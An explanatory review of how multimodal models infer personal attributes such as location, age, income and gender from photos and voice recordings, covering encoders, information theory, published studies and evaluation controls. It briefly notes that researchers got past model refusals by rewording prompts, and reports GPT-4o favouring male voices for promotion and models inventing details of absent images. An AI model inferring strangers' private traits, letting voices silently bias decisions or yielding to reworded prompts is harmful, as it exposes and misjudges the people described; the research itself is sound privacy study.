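# Unintended cross-modal inference of personal attributes by multimodal models

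## How multimodal models pick up information about people

A photograph of a street corner can reveal the city without a sign naming it, and a voice recording can reveal the speaker's rough age without the speaker mentioning it. People have always made such inferences, and researchers have long built programs that infer one trait at a time. General-purpose AI models now infer many traits at once, mostly as a by-product of training for other things.

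A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, still images, sound or video. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one of them, and the common types are vision-language models and audio language models. A personal attribute is a fact about someone, such as their age, health, income, home location, voice or name. Attribute inference means working out such a fact from data that does not state it. The person the inference is about, called the subject, is often not the person using the model. For example, a user can upload a stranger's holiday photo and ask where the stranger lives.

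### From pixels and sound waves to vectors

A language model calculates with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. Images and sounds have no tokens to look up, so a separate neural network, called an encoder, computes vectors from the raw signal.

Qwen3.5-Omni, for example, accepts text, images, sound and video. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), it resamples a recording to 16,000 measurements per second and computes a spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands, with a new row every 10 milliseconds. The encoder then condenses this table to one vector for roughly every 160 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech become about 62 vectors.

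In many models a further component, the projector, converts the encoder's vectors to the size the language model works with. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, write the next step as an equation:

Z = [φₐ(xₐ) ‖ φₜ(xₜ)]

Here xₐ is the sound, xₜ is the written prompt, φₐ and φₜ turn them into vectors, and ‖ means placing one sequence after the other. The language model then produces its answer token by token, giving each candidate yᵢ a probability P(yᵢ | Z, y₍<ᵢ₎) that depends on the whole combined sequence Z and the answer so far. Models process photographs in the same way. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) explains that both proprietary and open vision-language models turn the image into token embeddings and feed them to the language model along with the text.

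Nobody has to define "age" or "city" anywhere along this route. The vectors hold whatever training led the encoder to keep.

### Why training keeps traits nobody asked for

These systems learn from paired data, such as an image and its caption or a recording and its transcript. Qwen3.5-Omni's developers trained its audio encoder on 40 million hours of paired sound and text, and the full model on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material. In the first stage, they froze the language model and adapted the encoders to it. In the second, they trained all parameters together on about 4 trillion tokens of text, sound, images and video. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) describes a smaller model, with about 9 billion parameters, that is also trained jointly, so errors in its output are used to correct the encoders too.

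Training adjusts a model to give the correct next token a higher probability. Suppose a photo's caption reads "my grandfather outside his flat in Naples". A model that links wrinkles to "grandfather" and a certain style of shutter to "Naples" will predict that caption better than one that does not. Models also learn correlations between a person's traits. If people with a certain accent talk about farming more often than others, training strengthens the link between the accent and the occupation because it slightly lowers the error. The training objective has no term that separates acceptable correlations from intrusive ones.

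Image encoders keep a good deal of information that no one asked for. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 image encoders for traces of how a picture was taken and processed. They trained a simple linear classifier on each encoder's embeddings. With the best encoders, it could tell which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had undergone more than 80% of the time. It could also predict the camera's manufacturer better than chance, even after the researchers blacked out 95% of the picture. Encoders trained on image-text pairs generally kept the strongest traces. The researchers suspect that this is because their training rarely includes deliberate image distortions, which would teach an encoder to ignore such details. A camera's manufacturer is not a personal attribute, but the experiment shows that embeddings can keep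 a lot of information unrelated to what a picture depicts.

In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a small network only to classify faces by gender. A second classifier could then predict race from the network's internal vectors with 62% accuracy, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common group. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in those photographs, so correlation with the training target cannot fully explain the result. Even when a network had seen faces of only one race, a classifier could predict race from its vectors with about 61% accuracy. Song and Shmatikov conjecture that the lower layers of a network learn general-purpose features that are also useful for other tasks. If they are right, a model can pick up a trait either because the trait helped with prediction or because the features that helped with prediction also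 happen to describe the trait.

### Attribute inference as a formal rule

Let u stand for the observed features (the words of a comment, say, or the embeddings of a photo) and let v range over the possible values of the attribute. The best single answer is the value with the highest probability given the features:

v̂ = arg max over v of P(v | u)

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) fill in missing fields of a record, which statisticians call imputation, by choosing the value v that is most probable given the known features u. By Bayes' theorem, P(v | u) is proportional to P(u | v) × P(v), so the choice depends on how typical the features are of people with that value and how common the value is. If the features carry no information about the value, this rule returns the most common one.

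*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about an intersection where they always get stuck waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre typical of Melbourne. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 users of the forum lives in Melbourne, that 1 in 200 of those mentions hook turns, and that 1 in 100,000 users elsewhere does. Melbourne then gets a weight of 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00005, and everywhere else combined gets 0.99 × 0.00001 = 0.0000099. This one clue raises the probability that the commuter lives in Melbourne from 1% to about 83%.

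Jayaraman and Evans use "attribute inference" more narrowly, for attacks on the people in a model's training data. The attacker knows part of a training record and queries the model to recover the rest. Attackers who could only send queries and read the answers rarely learned anything that ordinary imputation could not have revealed. They mostly learned about the population, and the risk was the same for people outside the training data. Later work, including that of Staab and colleagues, applies the term to any text or image a user gives a model, and the rule above covers that case unchanged.

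### What a transcript leaves out

What a system can pick up about a speaker depends largely on what reaches its language model. A cascaded system transcribes speech with a separate recogniser and passes on only the transcript, while an end-to-end audio model processes the sound itself. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) classes early Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT's first voice mode as cascaded. OpenAI's *Introducing the Realtime API* (2024) gave the loss of emotion, emphasis and accents as a reason to abandon that design.

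The company's newer system, GPT-Live, streams audio directly into a voice model that can listen and speak at once. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes how this model passes harder questions to a frontier model such as GPT-5.5. In parallel, a server uses partial transcripts to divide the conversation into messages, because the chat window and parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work with messages. One product can therefore contain a component that receives the voice and others that receive text.

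Information theory sets a ceiling on what the transcript can reveal. Let V be the attribute, A the audio and T the transcript. The mutual information I(V;A) = H(V) − H(V | A) measures, in bits, how much the audio reduces uncertainty about the attribute. The recogniser computes T from A and nothing else, so for someone who already has the audio the transcript adds nothing about V: I(V;T | A) = 0. Now write out in two ways what audio and transcript together carry about V:

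I(V;A,T) = I(V;A) + I(V;T | A) = I(V;A)

I(V;A,T) = I(V;T) + I(V;A | T)

It follows that I(V;A) = I(V;T) + I(V;A | T). The last term cannot be negative, so I(V;T) ≤ I(V;A), which is the data-processing inequality. Billa (2026) calls the difference between the two sides the "acoustic surplus" in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*.

Two speakers, aged 25 and 70, each record the sentence "I'll take the early train tomorrow" many times. A listener hears one recording from a speaker chosen by coin toss. Before it plays, the uncertainty about the speaker's age V is 1 bit. The transcript T is the same for both speakers, so I(V;T) = 0, and someone who reads only the transcript can do no better than chance. If the voices differ only in a slight tremor, present in 80% of the older speaker's recordings and 20% of the younger one's, the audio A provides I(V;A) = 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, and a listener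 who guesses the more likely age will be right 80% of the time. If the older speaker had instead said "I've taken the early train ever since I retired", the transcript would also have revealed the age. A cascade passes on only the transcript, so it removes clues in the voice but not in the wording.

He and colleagues ran something close to this on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They had 43 synthetic voices speak the same sentence of self-praise by a construction worker and asked the model whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 35% of the female ones. A cascade given identical transcripts would have had no basis for the difference. Some other versions of the task produced less bias or none, so this is better evidence that the voice affected the output than that the model had a stable preference.

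### Information in the vectors, information in the answer

The inequality holds for an observer with unlimited computing power, which actual models lack. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text but which a reader with limited computing power can use only after decryption. Processing can therefore increase the amount of *usable* information. Transcribing audio may similarly increase what a language model can use if it handles text better than sound.

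Billa's experiments suggest that end-to-end speech models often behave like cascades, which transcribe speech and pass the text to a language model. He compared speech models with cascades built on the same language model, so that differences in reasoning ability would not affect the result. One end-to-end model, Ultravox, agreed with its matching cascade almost perfectly when sorting news by topic (0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), as expected for a task that the words alone settle. Recognising emotions in television dialogue is a more telling test. The three open end-to-end models had access to the sound but showed no visible benefit from it, scoring between 30% and 44%, while the strongest cascade scored 52%.

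When a speech model misidentifies a speaker's tone, the information is probably still present in its encoder. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, such as happy, sad and whispering. A simple classifier could identify the style from the late encoder layers of four models with 82–85% accuracy, against a chance level of 14%. One of the four, Whisper, was trained only for transcription. When asked to describe the tone, the other three models were right only 20%, 23% and 54% of the time. The researchers attribute the lead of the best one, Qwen2.5-Omni, to its also having been trained to generate speech.

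Speaking style is not quite a personal attribute, and the study left out accent and identity. Still, a wrong or missing answer is weak evidence that a trait is absent from the vectors. Song and Shmatikov showed in 2019 that an outsider can attach a new classifier to a finished network's internal layers and, with a little extra training, repurpose it for a task its makers never intended.

### From one trait at a time to many

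Each older system for attribute inference was built for a single task. Author profiling, the study of inferring a writer's traits from text, relied largely on data sets from an annual competition called PAN. These data sets, often made up of tweets, had labels for one to three attributes, commonly gender and age. Image researchers trained classifiers to recognise the sex, age or clothing of people in images, and speech researchers trained a separate model for each task. These systems needed labelled examples of each trait they inferred, which kept the range of traits small.

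Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that general language models had made that step unnecessary. They collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled them by hand for eight attributes: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then asked nine off-the-shelf models to guess these attributes from the comments. GPT-4 was the most accurate. Its first guess was right in 85.5% of cases, and one of its top three guesses was right in 95.2%. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). The researchers estimated that using the models cost a hundredth as much as using human labellers. After a commercial anonymisation tool had removed explicit mentions of places, GPT-4 still guessed location correctly 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

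Those models are now outdated, and their scores also need careful interpretation. Labellers judged the "right" values themselves, using search engines and the names of the forums, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers. The researchers also drew comments from forums likely to contain personal details. About a quarter of the labels fell in the easiest category, where people tend to state the fact more or less outright and the model doesn't need to infer it. But accuracy was still fairly high on the harder cases. For the attributes that the anonymisation tool covered, it was 85% in the easiest category and 69% in the hardest. Accuracy also rose with model size, from 51% for Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters to 66% with 70 billion.

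Researchers extended this work to images within a year. Tömekçe and colleagues asked vision-language models to infer attributes of Reddit users from photographs they had posted, most of which showed no people. In one example, GPT-4V recognised a Green Bay Packers logo on a dormitory wall and inferred that the occupant lived in Wisconsin. The best model was correct up to 77.6% of the time across all attributes. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues asked 13 audio models to infer eight attributes from recordings, including gender, income and health. Most of the models nearly always identified gender correctly.

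## What makes an inference cross-modal, and what makes it unintended

### The strict and the broad sense of "cross-modal"

In the strict sense, an inference is cross-modal if the attribute belongs to a different modality than the input, as when a model infers a face from a voice. *Speech2Face* (Oh, Dekel et al., 2019) trained a network to do this with millions of YouTube clips of people talking. An existing face-recognition network, which describes a face with 4,096 numbers, processed one frame from each clip. The new network learned to predict those numbers from up to six seconds of the person's speech, and a separate decoder turned the prediction into a front-facing portrait.

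This training relied only on faces and voices occurring together, without labels for the speakers' ages or ethnicities, yet the portraits reflected age, gender and, less evenly, ethnicity. They looked like average faces rather than recognisable individuals. Oh and colleagues also warn that a portrait may show traits with no physical link to speech. If many speakers of one language in the training data share a hair colour, the network may give that hair colour to anyone who speaks the language.

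The strict sense of "cross-modal" covers only attributes that have a modality of their own, such as a voice or a face. It excludes age, income and home town, which are neither sounds nor images. The broad sense covers inferring any attribute that the input does not openly show or state, such as income from a recording or a city from a photo. Most published evidence concerns the broad sense, so it is of little use for judging how well models can match voices to faces.

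When a model receives several inputs at once, it can be hard to tell which of them an inference came from. *MultiVox* (2025), a benchmark for voice assistants that also process images, includes questions that require the assistant to infer the speaker's gender from their voice. A Qwen model gave a neutral answer to 60% of them. When it did commit to a gender, the picture and the content of the question seemed to influence it more than the voice did. Someone who saw only the answers could easily have attributed them to the voice.

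### Unintended by whom

An inference can be unintended because the developer did not aim for it, the user did not ask for it, or the subject did not expect it. Often only one or two of these are true.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that its developers noticed during development that it could recognise many places, and built a test called Country211 to measure this. They also tested CLIP on an established set of photos with known coordinates by having it compare each one with a million reference images. It placed 14% of the photos within a kilometre and 33% within 25 kilometres, about as well as several systems designed for the task. If someone uses such a model to find out where a stranger took a holiday photo, the user intends the inference, but the developer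 never set out to teach the model to make it and the stranger never meant to reveal the location.

Users can also get something they did not ask for. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the company's first widely available GPT-4 model with image input, describes a test in which someone asked an early version to advise the woman in a picture, and its advice focused on her body weight. Sometimes nobody involved intends the result. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that during testing the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice, though this was copying within one modality and not attribute inference.

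A subject's expectations are harder to establish, and depend partly on what people nearby can perceive anyway. Blind and low-vision testers of an app built on GPT-4V wanted it to describe the people they met, which would have told them only what a sighted person sees at a glance. Someone who posts a photo of their breakfast is less likely to expect a stranger to learn from it which city they live in. People who learn that models can locate photos may come to expect it without having agreed to it, so expectation is a poor substitute for consent.

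### OpenAI's two categories

In the GPT-4o report, OpenAI divides inferences about speakers into two categories. "Ungrounded inference" covers traits that "could not be determined solely from audio content". OpenAI lists race, socioeconomic status or occupation, religious beliefs, personality, political attributes, intelligence, appearance, gender identity, sexual preference and criminal history. "Sensitive trait attribution" covers traits that could plausibly be determined from audio, such as accent or nationality. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse questions that call for ungrounded inference, such as how intelligent a speaker is, and to hedge its answers to questions about sensitive traits ("they sound like they have a British accent").

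The same trait can fall into different categories depending on the input. In the 2023 report on images, OpenAI treated race as a sensitive trait and tested how accurately the model recognised it from faces. Its examples of ungrounded inferences were answers to questions such as "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?" When the input is a voice, inferring race counts as ungrounded. These classifications are consistent because a face and a voice carry different information, but someone has to decide, for each kind of input, which traits can be determined from it.

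OpenAI does not specify how much certainty "determined" requires. Let V be the trait and A the recording. If the recording has to remove all uncertainty about the trait, so that H(V | A) = 0, hardly any trait qualifies. Even nationality fails, because an accent reflects where someone learned to speak, which may not be their country of citizenship. If the recording only has to carry some information about the trait, so that I(V;A) > 0, several traits on the ungrounded list probably qualify. The word "plausibly" puts the threshold somewhere in between.

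Intelligence is a doubtful example of an ungrounded trait, though OpenAI uses it as one. In *Convergence of Stranger Ratings of Personality and Intelligence*, Borkenau and Liebler (1993) had strangers rate people they had seen on film. The ratings were related to those people's intelligence test scores only when the film had sound. *The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence* (Gifford and Reynolds, 2001) found that five behavioural cues accounted for nearly half the variance in measured intelligence, and that audible cues mattered much more than visible ones. Judges were more accurate with sound alone than with sound and picture together. Some of the information may have been in the speakers' choice of words, but a recording also contains those words.

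People can also hear some signs of social class. Scientific American's *Americans Are Fast to Judge Social Class* describes experiments by Michael Kraus and his colleagues at Yale. After hearing seven words from each speaker, listeners could tell who had been to college 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. In another experiment, people either heard 90-second recordings of speakers talking about themselves without mentioning their class, or read the transcripts. Those who heard the recordings judged class more accurately.

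The evidence on personality is weaker. Scherer (1978), in *Personality inference from voice quality*, masked the content of recordings of 24 American men and asked listeners to judge their personalities. Only the judgements of extroversion correlated significantly with ratings from the men's peers. *Feasibility of Big Data Analytics to Assess Personality Based on Voice Analysis* reviews early experiments in which listeners agreed strongly with one another about a speaker's personality but were not always right. This supports OpenAI's worry about bias, since a model that learns from human descriptions could learn shared stereotypes about voices as easily as facts.

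Results from audio models do not match OpenAI's division well either. The open models that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 26% on accent, which OpenAI considers plausible to infer, and also 26% on income, which is close to the "socioeconomic status" on its ungrounded list. This comparison is rough, since the answer options may differ between the two. One model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, reached 61% on income and 58% on education. No other model exceeded 21% on education, so that score needs an explanation before it is taken as evidence that education can be inferred from voice.

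A model's failure to infer a trait is weak evidence that the input lacks the necessary information, as the tests of speaking style showed, but a well-controlled success shows that the information was there. As models improve, fewer traits will therefore tend to be classed as ungrounded, and the main harm will change. OpenAI associates ungrounded inference with stereotyping and unfair decisions, and sensitive trait attribution with surveillance. For example, as a model gets better at guessing someone's religion, the main risk shifts from mislabeling them to exposing their actual religion.

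Refusing to estimate a speaker's intelligence can still be sensible. A model that is right 60% of the time makes many mistakes, and an employer might act on its answers. The reason to refuse is then the potential harm from errors and misuse, not a lack of information in the sound.

### What "emergent" adds

Researchers often call such skills emergent. Wang and colleagues describe the leakage of personal attributes as an "emergent property of pre-training". The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* finds no consensus on what the term means.

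In its loosest use, "emergent" describes how a skill came about. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) defines emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". This covers both CLIP's recognition of places and a language model's grammar, which its developers wanted. Emergent skills in this sense can therefore be intended or unintended.

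Another definition of emergence is based on scale. Wei and colleagues (2022), quoted in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. On three-digit addition, for instance, a model with 6 billion parameters was right 1% of the time, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%.

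Such jumps can depend on how researchers score answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) cites evidence that measures of this kind largely explain why abilities seem to appear suddenly, although Krakauer and colleagues note that other studies dispute how general this is. Scores for locating photos have the same problem. CLIP placed 14% of photos within one kilometre but 79% within 2,500 kilometres, so whether it counts as having the skill depends on the chosen radius.

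Krakauer and colleagues would call a model's ability emergent only if the network had formed new, simplified internal representations that support it. In physics, for example, a fluid has emergent properties such as pressure, which allow people to predict its behaviour without tracking every molecule. For other abilities, they think "learning" and "inference" are adequate words. A benchmark score cannot show that an ability is emergent in this sense, because it does not measure the network's internal organisation.

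Many of these skills are also predictable from the training data, as with the caption that links a style of shutter to Naples. CLIP's developers wrote that training on free text probably teaches a model proper nouns as well as common nouns. They also trained two versions of CLIP on different image collections of the same size. A simple classifier using the first version's embeddings scored 23% on Country211, compared with 17% for the second. Without such a classifier, the two versions did equally badly. The developers suspect that such gaps reflect how much relevant material each collection contains.

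A skill that someone could have predicted this way is not emergent in Wei's sense, but it can still be unintended. The makers of a hay-fever pill may know that it causes drowsiness without wanting it to, though knowing makes them more responsible for the side effect. By 2023 OpenAI was testing GPT-4V's ability to locate photos before release, and reported that the model could usually narrow the location only to the city. After that, the company could call the skill unintended but not unforeseen. "Unintended by the developer" is therefore the more useful description, and "emergent" is informative only when there is evidence of a sudden or unpredicted change.

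### Six cases

| Case | Cross-modal inference? | Who typically did not intend or expect it |
|---|---|---|
| An address legible on an envelope | No, the model reads it | Subject |
| An accent in a recording | No, it is audible, but inferring nationality from it counts in the broad sense | Subject, if anyone |
| A pub sign that leads to a city | Broad sense | Developer and subject |
| A voice generated from a face | Strict sense | Subject, if the system was built for this |
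| Ethnicity from an X-ray | Broad sense | Developer, user and subject |
| A hiring recommendation that shifts with the voice | Broad sense, if the model infers a trait at all | Developer, user and subject |

A model that reads the address on an envelope in a photo makes no inference, although revealing the address may do more harm than most inferences. The model does make an inference if it concludes that the person in the photo lives there, since they may only be visiting. Reading text in images was itself once an unintended skill. CLIP's developers noticed that the model was beginning to do it, just as they noticed that it recognised places.

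A listener can hear an accent just as someone looking at a photo can see hair colour. Calling the accent Scottish classifies what the listener hears, but concluding that the speaker grew up in Scotland or holds a British passport requires inferring something the recording does not contain. OpenAI puts accent and nationality in the same category, but only nationality requires this inference.

With the pub sign, the model reads the name and combines it with what it has learned about pubs. How much the name reveals depends on how common it is. "The Red Lion" hardly narrows down the location in Britain, while a name that only one pub uses identifies the pub. A developer may well have wanted the model to read signs and learn about pubs without intending it to combine the two to locate people. The user, however, may have uploaded the picture for that purpose.

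Generating a voice from a face is the clearest case of cross-modal inference, and often the most deliberate. *Vclip* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to produce a plausible voice for a given portrait. The developer and anyone who uses such a system for this purpose intend the inference, although the person in the portrait may never have expected it. If a general video model gave a pictured person a fitting voice without being asked, the user would not have intended the inference, and perhaps the developer would not have either.

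In the X-ray case, suppose a hospital uses a model trained only to detect disease, but the model's vectors also indicate the patient's ethnicity. Nobody intended this, and nobody may ever notice. Song and Shmatikov found something similar in a network trained only to classify faces by gender. A second classifier could use the network's vectors to pick out the right person among 500 about a third of the time, compared with 1.4% for always naming the most common one. Whoever attaches such a classifier intends to infer the attribute, even if the developer did not. Until someone does, the vectors contain information about the attribute, but nobody has inferred it.

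### Stated and silent inference

In most of these cases, the model's output names the attribute, such as a city or a nationality, so the reader can check it, object to it or act on it. The hiring recommendation is different because it mentions no trait. An inference is silent if a model works out an attribute and the attribute affects the output without appearing in it. An experiment by He and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended promotion more often for male than for female voices speaking the same sentence. They use the term "implicit use" for a model drawing on features of the voice that the task neither requires nor is meant to involve.

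Let Y be the recommendation, T the words and V the speaker's gender. The voice makes a difference between the groups if

P(Y | T, V = female) ≠ P(Y | T, V = male)

This shows that something in the voices affected the result, but the model may have responded to pitch alone without inferring the speaker's gender. Researchers could test this by adding deep female voices and high male ones and checking whether the recommendations follow gender or pitch. If they follow pitch, the model has not inferred a personal attribute, although women with high voices still lose promotions.

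People do something similar. In another of Kraus's experiments, 274 people with hiring experience heard or read job candidates' answers to the question "How would you describe yourself?" They rated candidates of higher social class as more competent and offered them higher salaries. Scientific American suggests that employers may discriminate this way without realising it.

Silent inference is also harder to prevent. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about a speaker's age or wealth, but an employer who asks only whether to promote someone has not asked such a question. A low score on questions about gender is weak evidence against silent inference, because the voice can affect a recommendation even if the model refuses to name the speaker's gender. To detect the effect, someone has to submit the same words in many different voices and compare the answers.

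## How to tell inference from guessing and from memory

Suppose a model hears a recording and correctly answers that the speaker is a woman of about forty. It may have inferred this from her voice. But it may also give that answer to every recording, she may have mentioned her birthday, she may be a lecturer whose biography was in the training data, or the women in this collection may all have used the same microphone. Any of these explanations could produce a high score, so anyone who wants to call the result an inference has to rule out the alternatives separately.

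| Rival explanation | Controls |
|---|---|
| The model guesses the commonest answer | Balance the classes; ask the same question with no input; swap in another person's photo or recording |
| It reads an open cue | Compare the sound with its transcript; mask legible text |
| It recalls the person or the data set | Use people and images from after the training cutoff; use private individuals; give only a name or pseudonym |
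| It exploits a confound | Test on silence or background alone; test on data collected elsewhere |

### Guessing the common answer

Chance level is the accuracy a guesser would reach without looking at the input. With four equally common options it is 25%, but if 70% of the speakers in a test are men, a model that always outputs "man" scores 70%. Researchers can include equal numbers from each group or report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each group. With two groups, any constant answer then scores 50%.

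*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on yes-or-no questions about X-rays. In one set of 452 questions, the finding was always present, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. A language model that received no image scored 92% on this set. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, did answer "yes" every time, which gave it 60% accuracy but a balanced accuracy of exactly 50% across all the questions about findings.

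The researchers then kept each question and swapped in another patient's X-ray. For a yes-or-no attribute V and an answer Ŷ, the swap measures

J = P(Ŷ = yes | V = yes) − P(Ŷ = yes | V = no)

J equals sensitivity (the share of real cases a test detects) plus specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly rules out) minus 1. It is 0 for a model that ignores the image and 1 for a perfect model. J was between 0.23 and 0.42 for the four systems that used the image, and 0.01 for Mistral Small 4. Mistral Small 4 changed some answers, but about as often when the new patient had the same diagnosis as when the diagnosis was different. The same test would work for voices.

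Random choice is often too low a baseline. In *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025), all three text-only language models beat random choice on two audio benchmarks. Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, found that eight audio models kept 60–72% of their average scores on three general benchmarks when they received no audio. A question's wording can give away the answer, as in one that asked for the source of "the moo sound". Random choice already scores about 25%, which inflates these percentages. If we subtract that from the scores with and without audio, the models kept 29–45% of their above-chance performance.

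A better baseline is the blind prior, the answer a model tends to give when the input is empty. This answer depends on what counts as empty. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to about 30% of the questions about X-ray findings, but it never did when Lotfinia and colleagues gave it random noise or a photo of a cat. Foo and colleagues left the audio out altogether because a silent recording can itself affect the output.

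A test that tells the model to guess can underestimate the blind prior. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when asked the question as if the image were there. Frontier models from late 2025 confidently described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time, and the details they made up included number plates and locations.

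Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the input. This overcorrects, because it leaves only questions that all the models guessed wrong. On a microscopy benchmark with five answer options, deleting these questions lowered GPT-5.1's score from 62% to 15%, below the 20% expected from random choice. It is safer to keep all the questions and report accuracy with and without the input.

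A model can also use the input and still do little more than guess, such as when it hears a woman's voice and answers "nurse". This is an inference, but a crude one that treats her as an average member of a group. Testing the model on people who defy the stereotype shows whether it uses anything else. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave language models three facts about each of 150 invented people, a third of whom defied expectations, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. A judge model classed 42% of the models' claims about these people as stereotyped or fabricated. This included any claim that the three facts didn't support, even if it happened to be true, which is sensible because a lucky guess is not an inference.

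### Reading an open cue

In *MedMosaic* (2026), a benchmark of medical audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 60.5% with the recordings and 38.1% without them. When a recording includes speech, part of such a gain may come from the words, because removing the recording removes them along with the voice. To attribute a gain to the voice, researchers have to compare the sound with its transcript, as Wang and colleagues did in HearSay, their test of audio models.

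The equivalent for photographs is to mask legible text such as street signs. Any black box also damages the picture, so a fair comparison needs a second version with a box of the same size elsewhere. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with the regions of X-rays that radiologists had marked.

### Recalling the person or the data

A model that remembers a person from its training data can pass all the tests so far, because its answer changes when the person changes, it needs the input, and the transcript does not contain the answer. For example, a video model that gives a well-known presenter's face his real voice may be recalling him from its training data rather than inferring his voice from his face.

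The usual way to rule out memory is to test models on material released after their training cutoff. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took some of its audio from television dramas that premiered after September 2024, the cutoff for most of the models it used, and excluded sequels. Although the characters were new, a model may recognise an actor's voice from earlier work and know the actor's age. The test also becomes unreliable for later models, which may have been trained on the series. Testing on private individuals reduces the risk that a model has seen the person before but doesn't remove it, because many of them also have photos and recordings online.

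Researchers can also test for memorisation by asking about a person while withholding the evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gave models only the pseudonyms of people from a public collection of tweets, and no model located them better than a fixed guess of New York. Such a result is some evidence against memorisation, but the test gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorised. In experiments with *Hubble* (2025), a family of models built for studying memorisation, attackers did considerably worse at recovering personal details when they had only a name.

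### Exploiting a confound

*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) describes classifiers that distinguished people with Alzheimer's from healthy people using only the silent parts of a standard set of recordings. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) reported that these classifiers were nearly 100% accurate and looked for the same effect in five other collections of recordings.

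The scores here are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with 1 being perfect. In a collection of recordings of people who stutter, models identified where a recording took place from silence alone, with a score of up to 0.89. For dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech, models scored up to 0.90 on silence and up to 0.87 on full recordings. However, the dysarthria collection has only 15 speakers, so the test group contained about three.

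For depression, classifiers scored 0.66–0.74 on silence and 0.66–0.75 on full recordings. The similar scores may not be evidence of the same effect, because some of these classifiers may have learned almost nothing from either the silence or the speech. In that collection, 76% of the people were not depressed. If the test group had the same mix, a program that labelled everyone as not depressed would also have scored about 0.66.

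Confounds like these mainly affect classifiers trained on the collection that contains them. A general model that wasn't trained on that collection can't associate a certain hum with Alzheimer's unless it has learned a similar link elsewhere, for example that people recorded in clinics are often ill.

Whether a cue counts as a confound also depends on the claim. A model that uses a white coat to infer that someone is a doctor is making a real inference, which will often work outside the test. But if it uses the coat to infer that the person is healthy, because all the healthy volunteers were hospital staff, the inference works only in that dataset. Testing on data that other people gathered elsewhere helps to distinguish the two cases.

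Asking the model for its reasons is not a reliable substitute. In *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), vision-language models inferred attributes from everyday videos and sometimes cited common objects, such as mobile phones, that had made their inferences less accurate. The models that Asadi and colleagues tested gave equally fluent visual reasons for answers about images that did not exist.

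### Refusals and automated judges

In HearSay, the judge model has instructions to mark every refusal as inaccurate. An audio version of GPT-4o scored 21% on education, far below the 58% of Qwen3-Omni-Flash, but it had refused 65% of the questions. If r is the refusal rate and a is the accuracy on the questions a model does answer, then

reported accuracy = (1 − r) × a

Here a = 0.207 / 0.35 = 59%, about the same as Qwen's score. The model may have answered only the easier questions, so 59% may not be its true ability either. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 21% to 86%.

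The 21% alone does not show that the model cannot infer education, because a model that refuses one prompt may answer another. Tömekçe and colleagues got around refusals by vision-language models with simple changes in wording. Accuracy and refusal rate therefore need separate columns. In *GeoText User Geolocation*, a chart of results from Anthropic's test with tweets, a user whom the model declined to locate counts as a miss at every distance.

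Refusals can also make a baseline look too low. In *ESCUCHA* (2026), a benchmark of Spanish speech, two Gemma 4 models given only the text scored 24% and 20%, close to the 23% for random choice, but they had refused to answer between a third and a half of the questions. A text-only Qwen model reached 41%. Using the Gemma scores as the baseline would make the audio seem more useful than it is.

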